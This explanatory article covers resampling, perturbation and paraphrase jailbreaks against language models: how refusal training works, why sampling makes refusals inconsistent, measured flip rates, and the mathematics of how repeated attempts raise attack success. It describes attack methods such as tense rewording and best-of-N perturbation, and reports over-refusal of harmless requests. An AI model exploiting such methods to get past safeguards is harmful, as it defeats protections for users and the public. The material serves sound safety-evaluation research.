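# Resampling and paraphrase jailbreaks, and the inconsistent refusals they exploit

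## What are resampling and paraphrase jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to comply with a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse. Resampling and paraphrase jailbreaks are among the simplest kinds. The attacker resends a refused request, either word for word (resampling) or slightly reworded (paraphrase), until a response contains the harmful material. This requires no access to the model's internals, and it works because a model that refuses a request once does not necessarily refuse it every time. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's summary of the report of the same name, lists rephrasing among the ways users can still obtain harmful outputs.

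### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage, the model has little tendency to refuse anything, or even to answer in an orderly way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example in which a large model at this early stage receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Further training turns such a model into a chat model, which answers most questions and refuses some.

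That training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with the response the model should imitate, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of that response. If the request is x and the response consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives every token of the demonstrated response a high probability. A refusal enters this process as one more text to copy. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), for instance, paired harmful requests translated into Arabic with refusals, and mixed these with ordinary helpful conversations in proportions from 70 to 95 percent helpful. But no developer can write a refusal for every possible wording of every harmful request. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal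 Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out, the model has to generalise from a few examples of each harmful behaviour.

Preference training comes next. Each training item holds a request, two whole responses and a judgement of which is better. In the classic method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to score responses. If it scores the chosen response r₁ and the rejected one r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen one is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), so training widens the gap between the scores until the predictions fit the judgements. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chat model towards responses that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the chat model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, SFT supplies a particular response to learn, while preference training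 indicates what a better response looks like and which kinds to avoid.

Preference pairs can teach a model to answer harmless requests as well as to refuse harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* used 10,000 pairs built on harmful requests and 10,000 built on harmless ones. In one version of the harmless set, the rejected response was a refusal, so that the model would learn to prefer a helpful answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, reports that a model trained with SFT on the study's smaller, higher-quality dataset refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests. Adding DPO cut that to 11 percent, and the model still refused every harmful request in the test. The study concludes that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. This describes the Hausa result well but is probably too simple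 as a general rule, since the demonstrations used in SFT also carry information about when to refuse.

The result is a refusal boundary, the division between requests a model answers and requests it declines. Developers may have a written policy, but the boundary exists only in the model's behaviour, and it can be irregular. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. One version of Meta's Llama 2 would explain how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, yet it declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Declining a harmless request like that is called over-refusal, and it is the drawback of making a model more cautious.

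### Why one request can get two answers

A chat model does not look up a stored reply. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

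P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

In a simplified case, a response has only two possible openings, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal scores 2 points higher. At temperature 1, the answer has a 12 percent chance. At temperature 0.5, its chance falls to about 2 percent. At temperature 0, the software always takes the likeliest token, so the answer never appears. Because the model computes every later token from the text so far, one unlikely draw near the start can lead to a quite different response.

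In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave a model the same request for a copyrighted passage 20 times, varying only the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws). The model refused ten times, gave a partial answer seven times and complied three times. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, which Larsen attributes partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors that run the model and partly to errors in labelling the responses.

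### What counts as success

Research on jailbreaks needs a rule for deciding when one has worked, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets one out. An attacker starts with a base request that states the harmful goal, and may transform its wording or change the system's settings. A judge then decides whether the system's response meets the criteria for success, measured against the base request rather than the altered wording. In this scheme, leaving the request unchanged counts as a trivial transformation, so asking again belongs to the same family as more elaborate attacks.

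The judge can be a person, another language model or a crude program that searches for stock refusal phrases. Judges do not always agree. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied three judges to their attack, they got three different success rates for the same target model. People also disagree sometimes. Röttger and colleagues had two annotators sort each response into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal, and the two agreed on 94 to 98 percent of responses, depending on the model.

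Researchers calculate two quantities from the judge's verdicts. The compliance probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt at a given request gets a harmful answer. The attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts requests with at least one success, not successful attempts. Suppose a researcher tries 100 requests 50 times each, and 30 of the requests yield exactly one harmful answer each. ASR@50 is then 30 percent, although only 30 of the 5,000 attempts, or 0.6 percent, succeeded. Reading the 30 percent as the chance that the next attempt will work would overstate that chance by a factor of fifty.

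### Three ways of trying again

Resampling means sending exactly the same request again to get a new random response. The attacker relies entirely on randomness in the output. Because the wording doesn't change, each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding.

A perturbation is a random change to how a request is written, such as its spelling or capitalisation, that leaves the meaning readable. The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) sends up to N randomly perturbed versions of a request and counts as a success if any response is harmful. A person would read all the versions as the same sentence, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens each time, and its chance of complying may differ from one version to the next. The chance that a single perturbed attempt succeeds is the average of those chances over all the versions the attacker might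 draw.

A paraphrase rewords the request while keeping its meaning. Another language model can do the rewriting, as it did when Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned direct requests into questions about the past. People can sometimes disagree about whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. A question about how people once did something is, on its face, a question about history, and Röttger and colleagues include questions about historical events among those that a well-behaved model should answer. The judge compares the response with the original request, which partly settles the matter because a general historical account need not count as a successful jailbreak.

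Perturbations and paraphrases depend mainly on the model's sensitivity to its input. The difference from resampling is visible at temperature 0, where the output has almost no randomness. A model that has refused a request will nearly always refuse the identical request again, but it may still answer a reworded version. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating the plain request at temperature 0 helped very little, while perturbed requests kept succeeding. At higher temperatures, each new attempt in a best-of-N attack varies both the wording and the random sampling of the response, so researchers can't tell from one success which of them overturned the refusal unless they hold one fixed and vary the other.

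### A short history

The research began in 2023, when Huang and colleagues sampled responses from chat models under many decoding settings, meaning temperature and related rules that limit which tokens the software may draw. Chouldechova and colleagues later re-ran the experiment on two of the models and traced the higher success rates to the combination of random settings and many draws per request, rather than to the settings alone. In July 2024 Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that changing a request's tense was often enough to overturn a refusal, and in November *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) showed that random changes to individual characters could do it too. Best-of-N jailbreaking followed in December, when Hughes and colleagues obtained harmful answers to about half or more of the test requests from every text model they attacked. They published the work at NeurIPS 2025,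 a leading machine-learning conference. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derived how success grows with repeated attempts when the chance of success differs from problem to problem. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) used a model of this kind for jailbreaks, treating each attempt as a toss of a coin with unknown bias.

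Most of this work measures how often refusals fail, and much less of it examines why refusals vary. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* explicitly leaves the role of training data to future research.

### Inconsistent data and inconsistent models

One possible cause of inconsistent refusals is disagreement among the people who write the training demonstrations. Suppose a developer asks three annotators to write the ideal reply to a harmless question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One lists the combinations because the question is plainly about safety. Another declines because the list could help someone make a poisonous gas. The third warns against mixing cleaners in general and leaves out the list. All three were careful, but the policy they were working from may not cover the case.

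If all three replies go into the training set, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each one a third of the probability. At temperature 1, a user who asked the question repeatedly would then get the list, the refusal and the general warning about a third of the time each. In real datasets, conflicting replies probably come more often from similar questions that went to different annotators than from copies of the same question, and how far a model blends such examples has to be tested.

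Two kinds of inconsistency are easy to confuse here. Demonstration-level inconsistency means that the training examples include both refusals and answers to the same request or to equivalent ones. Anyone with the dataset could find it by reading the examples, without running a model. An inconsistent model is one that sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies, either across repeated draws or across equivalent wordings. Anyone who can query the model can measure this without seeing the training data. For commercial models, outsiders can usually examine only this second kind, since developers seldom release their training data.

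Inconsistent demonstrations and inconsistent replies can each occur without the other. A model trained on the three annotators' replies would look consistent at temperature 0, because it would give the same reply every time. A model trained on flawless demonstrations could still reply inconsistently to a request unlike anything in them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats human preferences as noisy and possibly heterogeneous, so conflicting judgements can also enter during preference training.

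The evidence on varying refusals is consistent with the annotator explanation but doesn't confirm it. Larsen found that refusals were least stable where the harm is ambiguous. Requests touching on copyright were by far the least stable category, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. One would expect annotators to disagree more about copyright than about self-harm. But Larsen did not examine the models' training data, and an ambiguous request might be hard for a model even if every annotator had followed the same rule. The central question is how much of the variation that these attacks exploit, if any, comes from contradictory demonstrations. If most of it does, a developer could weaken the attacks by making the demonstrations consistent, but if little of it does, an attacker would still have much the same chance of succeeding on the next try.

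## How often does a model change its answer to the same request?

Larsen made the most direct measurement, sending 876 harmful requests to four small models whose weights anyone can download. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B (B stands for billions of parameters). The requests came from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no attack wording added. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A language model then labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

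Larsen summarises the 20 labels for a request with a stability index, the share that agree with the most common label:

stability = max(refusals, partial answers, compliances) / 20.

A request that a model refuses 16 times and answers fully four times scores 0.8, and any score below 0.8 counts as unstable. The study also reports a flip rate, the share of requests that received more than one label. The flip rate is far more sensitive, since one response out of 20 with a different label counts as a flip.

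On average, the models changed their answers to 24.9 percent of requests, ranging from 18.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7 percent for Qwen 3 8B. Most of these requests still got the same label at least 16 times in 20. Only 6.7 to 12.0 percent of all requests, depending on the model, fell below that threshold and counted as unstable. Qwen 3 8B refused most often (92.5 percent of its responses) and also changed its answers most often, while Gemma did both least often, though with four models that could be a coincidence.

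### The effect of temperature

Each request has five responses, generated at a fixed temperature with only the random seed changed. The table gives the percentage of requests whose responses did not all receive the same label.

| Model | All 20 responses | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
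| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |

Averaged over the models, the flip rate rises from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1. The column for all 20 responses is higher partly because 20 responses are more likely to include a disagreement than five, so a flip rate means little without the number of responses.

Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of responses, so more variation did not mean more harmful answers overall. Larsen suspects this is because the text becomes less coherent. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) raised the temperature to 2, well above ordinary settings, on requests that the model refuses at temperature 0. Within four tokens, 43 percent of the responses had departed from the usual refusal opening. About half of those were still refusals in other words. The rest no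 longer matched any known refusal opening, though that alone does not make them harmful.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 responses per request at each temperature. The share of failures, which include missing refusals and harmful answers, rose from about 5.5 percent at temperature 0 to 7.6 percent at temperature 1. These averages can't show how often a model changes its answer, because a few requests that fail every time could produce the same figure as many requests that fail occasionally.

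Most safety tests send each request once. To see how often that gives a misleading label, Larsen treated the majority label over all 20 responses as correct and found that single responses from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with it 92.5 percent of the time. Using three responses raised agreement to 95.1 percent, and using ten raised it to 97.8 percent. A single response agreed 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0, where the comparison used only the five responses at that setting, and 90.3 percent of the time at temperature 1.

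These figures are reassuring if the goal is to learn a model's usual answer. They are less useful for assessing jailbreak risk, because a request refused 19 times in 20 counts as a refusal here, even though an attacker needs the model to comply only once.

### Which requests flip

Instability varied widely between categories of harm. Larsen sorted the requests into 12 categories and found that 89.3 percent of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, with an average stability of 0.568. Models complied fully with copyright requests 45.9 percent of the time. Larsen also found that 22 percent of hacking requests and 20 percent of misinformation requests were unstable. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, and their average stability was 0.990.

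The contrast between copyright and self-harm is large enough to take seriously, but the categories are rough. The test sets came without usable category labels, so Larsen assigned categories by keyword search, and 292 requests matched no keyword. Only 15 requests were about self-harm, and finding none of them unstable is compatible with a true rate of instability as high as about 18 percent.

Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" tended to get more stable answers, and requests of several sentences less stable ones, but both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21). A statistical model that used only surface features, such as word length and the number of sensitive terms, predicted instability moderately well. Within each language model, the requests it complied with more often also got less stable answers. Part of this link is arithmetic, because a model that refuses nearly everything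 can be unstable on a request only by sometimes not refusing it.

### How many flips involve a harmful answer?

In this study, a request can count as flipped without any response fully complying, such as when a model refuses 19 times and once adds a little hedged information. Larsen tested how much this matters by relabeling the partial answers. Counting them as compliance lowered the average flip rate from 24.9 to 17.8 percent, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4 percent. The 11.4 percent figure is the most relevant to jailbreaks because it includes only requests that got full compliance in some responses and not in others.

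The choice of judge also affects the measured flip rate. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 responses from two of the tested models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1 percent. Since most responses are refusals, two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree on about 71 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the responses where both judges gave the same label, the flip rate was 17.5 percent instead of 26.8 percent. Larsen warns against attributing the whole difference to judge error, because the responses the judges disagree on may be borderline.

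For roughly one request in nine, models of 7 to 12 billion parameters complied fully on some tries and not on others. Many of the least stable requests involved copyright. The study leaves open whether models of other sizes behave the same way.

### When the wording changes

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) varied the wording, which Larsen kept fixed, and set the temperature to 0. They built ParaGuard, a set of roughly 10,000 harmless requests in clusters. Each cluster combines one of 2,000 requests from existing collections, many of which merely sound risky, with five rewordings. Automatic checks required each rewording to score at least 0.60 for similarity of meaning to the original (where 1 is identical), differ enough in its characters to be a real rewrite, and fall within a set range when assessed by a group of safety classifiers.

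For each request that a model refuses, the method finds the five most similar requests that the same model accepted. It then scores how differently the model processes the refused request and each accepted one:

score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift compares the model's internal representations of the words. Probability shift compares the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and perplexity contrast compares how predictable each request as a whole is to the model. A request's confusion index is the average over its five neighbours. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refused requests with an index of at least 0.75.

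| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Confusion rate among refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2 | 50.13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1 | 47.92 |
| o3 | 8.15 | 29.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.29 | 41.30 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81 | 20.70 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65 | 40.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81 | 6.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90 | 2.45 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of requests, but their confusion rates differed by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses and how consistently it refuses are separate properties. They also found that Mistral 7B's refusals had a confusion rate of about 28 percent for riskier-sounding paraphrases and 59 percent for mild ones that stayed close to the original, so by this measure the model was less consistent when it had less reason to refuse.

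The general conclusion is plausible, but a slightly different threshold would change the confusion rates a great deal, because the threshold is 0.75 and the nine models' average confusion indices ranged from 0.670 to 0.754. A high score also means that the model processed two requests quite differently, which is an odd way to measure contradictory answers to equivalent requests. The five neighbours may not be paraphrases of the refused request. A cluster has at most six members, so if a model refuses two of them, at least one of the five accepted neighbours must come from outside the cluster. The share of clusters that contain both a refusal and an acceptance would be easier to interpret.

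ParaGuard contains only harmless requests, so every refusal is an over-refusal. It is evidence that the refusal boundary is uneven, but it does not show that rewording a harmful request gets a harmful answer. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, made small changes to harmful requests that the models refuse, while keeping their meaning. More than 20 percent of refusals flipped for some kinds of text, particularly ransomware notes, but none flipped for executable malware in either model. As with copyright and self-harm, the instability depended heavily on what the user requested.

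### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Their refusals could vary because the chain differs each time, or because the same chain can lead to different answers. To separate these two causes, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open reasoning models write five chains for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, then give five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The researchers compared the spread (standard deviation) of all the scores for a request with the average spread among answers that shared a chain.

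| Model | Spread over all answers | Spread with the reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall would occur even if the reasoning had no influence. Suppose one answer in 25 complies by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is then 0.196, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is only 0.08, because four of the groups contain no variation. Splitting the answers into groups can shrink the spread by a factor of up to about 2.5 when compliance is rare, and by less when it is common. This effect could explain the roughly twofold falls for the two DeepSeek models, but the fifteenfold fall for GPT-OSS-20B is far too large.

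Individual requests give clearer evidence about the DeepSeek models. Yamaguchi and colleagues took five chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written for one request and sampled ten answers from each. Three chains always led to refusal, and the other two always led to full compliance. The researchers had selected requests that showed this kind of pattern, so it isn't typical, but it is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

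In that model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores from 0.00 to 0.98 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. Its developer trained it to reason about safety policies, while both DeepSeek models learned by imitating text from a larger model. But the models also differ in size, so the training may not explain the difference.

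The opening sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that both models inherited the association between certain openings and refusal from that larger model. If they are right, both models learned from its demonstrations to refuse or comply depending on trivial differences in phrasing, though nobody has shown that the demonstrations contradicted one another.

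### What remains at temperature 0

The same request can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the model doesn't draw tokens at random and the seed should make no difference. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference in the total can change which one the model picks, and the responses differ from there.

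In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Sindiramutty (2026) measured this disturbance across six families of models and found that it was larger in less precise number formats. It was 8 times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, which keeps three more binary digits, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than in float32, which keeps another 13. In one experiment, a model was trained to widen the gap between the scores of its top two tokens. Where the model's choice of token still flipped, the median gap was 0.125 points. By the temperature formula, a gap of that size gives the two tokens about a 53 to 47 percent split at temperature 1.

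Identical responses to the same request can be rare. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response in all five runs at temperature 0 for 73.4 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same safety test twice at temperature 0, and at most one response in 100 matched exactly. Responses that differed typically shared their first 390 to 522 characters, but the two runs still ranked the models' safety differently.

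When a model's wording changes between runs, its decision to answer or refuse usually stays the same. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated a test in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, only 12 to 58 percent of responses were identical, but just 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts changed. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared three small models' answers to the same request under different batch conditions and found that 0.51 percent of safety labels changed. A reviewer read 63 apparent changes and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. Many of the others were refusals that the automatic scorer had misread because the wording was new.

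Kadadekar then widened the test to 15 models and found flip rates from 0.00 to 2.39 percent by automatic scoring. Across the models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The best evidence that batching causes the flips comes from retesting 55 earlier ones. Standard software reproduced 22 of them, while a version that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch reproduced none.

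Larsen's flip rates at temperature 0, between 4.9 and 12.0 percent, look high compared with these. They come from five runs instead of two and use three labels, which leaves more room for disagreement. They also include inconsistent labelling by the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently, so the judge caused at least nine of the 81 flips recorded for the model at this temperature. Models do sometimes change their decisions at temperature 0, but probably too rarely for an attacker to gain much by repetition alone.

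### Frontier models

The 2026 measurements on the strongest models mostly concern agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) ran the same agent tests repeatedly and measured the share that had failed at least once. That share rose from 3 percent after one run to 11 percent after ten for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23 to 51 percent for the much older GPT-4o. The benchmark also found that GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned about 5 percent of its initial refusals later in the same run, compared with 27 percent for GPT-4o.

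*BARC-Bench* (2026) tested agents five times on each of 110 tasks in which a harmless request could lead to a harmful action. GPT-6 Astra avoided safety violations in all five attempts on 72.7 percent of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1 percent. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe at least once on 51.8 percent of tasks, so on about 43 percent it was safe in some attempts and unsafe in others. Gemini 3.8 Flash had mixed results on about 23 percent.

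No model was perfectly consistent on either benchmark. The figures are not comparable with Larsen's, because an agent takes many steps, each of which can go wrong, and the tasks in *BARC-Bench* test whether it notices a danger while doing legitimate work. Neither benchmark measures how often a frontier chat model that has refused a plain harmful question answers it on another try.

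## How does repetition turn a small chance of compliance into a likely one?

A request that a model refuses 19 times in 20 has a compliance probability p of 0.05. Suppose the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

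1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.05 of success, 14 attempts give a 51 percent chance of at least one success, and 59 give a 95 percent chance. For N attempts, the chance is roughly N × p while that product is well below 1, so a second attempt nearly doubles it. Later attempts add less because an earlier one has probably succeeded already.

Resampling attempts can fairly be treated as independent if each one opens a new conversation, since the model then has no record of its earlier refusals. The assumption also holds for best-of-N jailbreaking when the attacker draws each perturbation afresh, with p averaged over the possible versions of the prompt. It would fail if the provider reacted to earlier attempts, for example by blocking the user.

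### Why the average rate is not enough

The formula applies to one request, while safety tests usually report an average over many. The three invented test sets below all have an average p of 1 percent. The other columns give the attack success rate in percent.

| How p varies across requests | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 0.01 | 1 | 9.6 | 63 | over 99.9 |
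| Half have p = 0.02, half have p = 0 | 1 | 9.1 | 43 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 has p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test that sends each request once would give all three sets the same score. Sending each request repeatedly gives them different scores, because repetition raises the success rate only for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. For a given average p, ASR@N is highest when every request has the same p, and any variation in p lowers it. Broadwater's average failure rate of 7.6 percent at temperature 1 could therefore correspond to an ASR@100 anywhere from 7.6 percent to more than 99.9 percent.

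The average p is enough to estimate how likely a provider's service is to give at least one harmful answer to anyone, a case that *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* also considers. If each of 100 attempts uses a randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent for all three test sets. ASR@N, by contrast, depends on how p varies between requests, because it measures how many different requests an attacker can eventually get answered.

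### How a spread of p produces a power law

For a single request with a chance p of success on each attempt, every further attempt multiplies the chance that all have failed by 1 − p. This chance therefore falls exponentially. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, the share of requests that had not yet yielded a harmful answer fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the number of attempts shrinks the remaining share by the same factor, whereas a fixed number of extra attempts would do the same under exponential decay.

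*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows that both can be true at once. Requests with a high p succeed early, so the ones that remain have ever lower values of p, and progress slows even though nothing about any single request has changed. The simplest example is a test set in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the chance of failure over all the requests gives

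1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1).

A tenth of the requests remain after 9 attempts, a hundredth after 99 and a thousandth after 999. No individual request behaves like this.

The same argument works for other distributions. Let f(p) be the density of requests at each value of p. The remaining share is the average of (1 − p)^N weighted by f(p). When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is almost zero unless p is around 1/N or smaller. Only the requests nearest to p = 0 still matter, so suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there, for some constants C and b. Substituting u = Np gives

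1 − ASR@N ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C × N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

The last integral defines the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole n. The smaller the exponent b, the more requests have a p very close to 0, and the more slowly extra attempts make progress. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, a true power law in N requires p to have a distribution of this form near zero.

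The paper checked this account against the data of Hughes and colleagues, which cover 159 harmful requests. The failure rate for each request fell exponentially with repeated attempts, and for most models the distribution of p had the required concentration near zero. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts and the success rate rose faster than any power law. The paper attributes this to the model having too few requests with a very small p.

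The reason p is distributed this way is less clear. The paper conjectures that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers give more attention to results that form a striking pattern. If so, the exponent depends on the test set as well as the model. The theorem also concerns what happens as p approaches zero, and 159 requests provide little evidence about values that small.

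### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To get numbers out of this theory, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A smaller α puts more requests near p = 0, and a larger β leaves fewer near p = 1. The average of p is α/(α + β). Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives

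1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

For large N the second ratio approaches N^(−α), which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

This is the power law again, with α as the exponent.

One of the paper's simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which makes the average p about 9 percent. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. At N = 100, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so ASR@100 is 1 − 1.69 × 0.158, or about 73 percent. At N = 1,000, the same calculation gives about 89 percent. If every request had a p of 9 percent, ASR@100 would be above 99.9 percent.

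The paper turns the formula into a forecasting method called SABER. A tester makes 100 attempts at each request and counts the successes. The tester then finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely, and extends the measured ASR@100 with

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@100) × (100/N)^α.

The obvious alternative, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, because it sets p to zero. But a request with p = 0.002 has an 82 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row and an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In the worked example, about 60 percent of the requests that fail the first 100 attempts would succeed before the thousandth.

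*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* tested SABER with three automated attacks, including best-of-N jailbreaking, on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, using two judges, for a total of twelve combinations with 159 requests each. According to the abstract, SABER's predictions of ASR@1,000 missed the measured values by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the twelve errors listed in the results average 1.66, which supports the abstract's figure.

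That is accurate enough to be useful, though some individual errors were larger. For best-of-N jailbreaking on GPT-4.1 mini with one of the judges, SABER predicted 82.5 percent and the measured rate was 88.6 percent. Halving the number of requests used for fitting raised the average error only slightly, from 1.7 to 2.1 points. The choice of judge made a larger difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the measured ASR@1,000 for best-of-N was 88.0 percent by one judge and 97.6 percent by the other. The fitted α and β therefore apply only to one combination of model, attack, judge and set of requests, and a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

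The Beta model also implies that every request eventually succeeds, because it assigns no probability to p = 0. The paper offers a variant in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. No finite number of attempts can prove that a request belongs to this group. A request that has failed 1,000 times could still have a small positive p, such as 0.001, in which case an attacker with enough attempts would eventually get an answer.

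### Does the curve turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, consider what happens if even the safest request has a real chance of failing. Let p_min be the lowest compliance probability in the population of requests. If the density of requests just above p_min follows a power of the distance from it, then for large N

1 − ASR@N ≈ A × (1 − p_min)^N × N^(−b),

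where A is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, p_min is 0 and the formula reduces to a power law. If p_min is above 0, the middle factor eventually takes over and the remaining share falls exponentially. With p_min = 0.01, that factor is 0.90 at N = 10, 0.37 at N = 100 and about 0.00004 at N = 1,000, so the change comes at around 1/p_min attempts.

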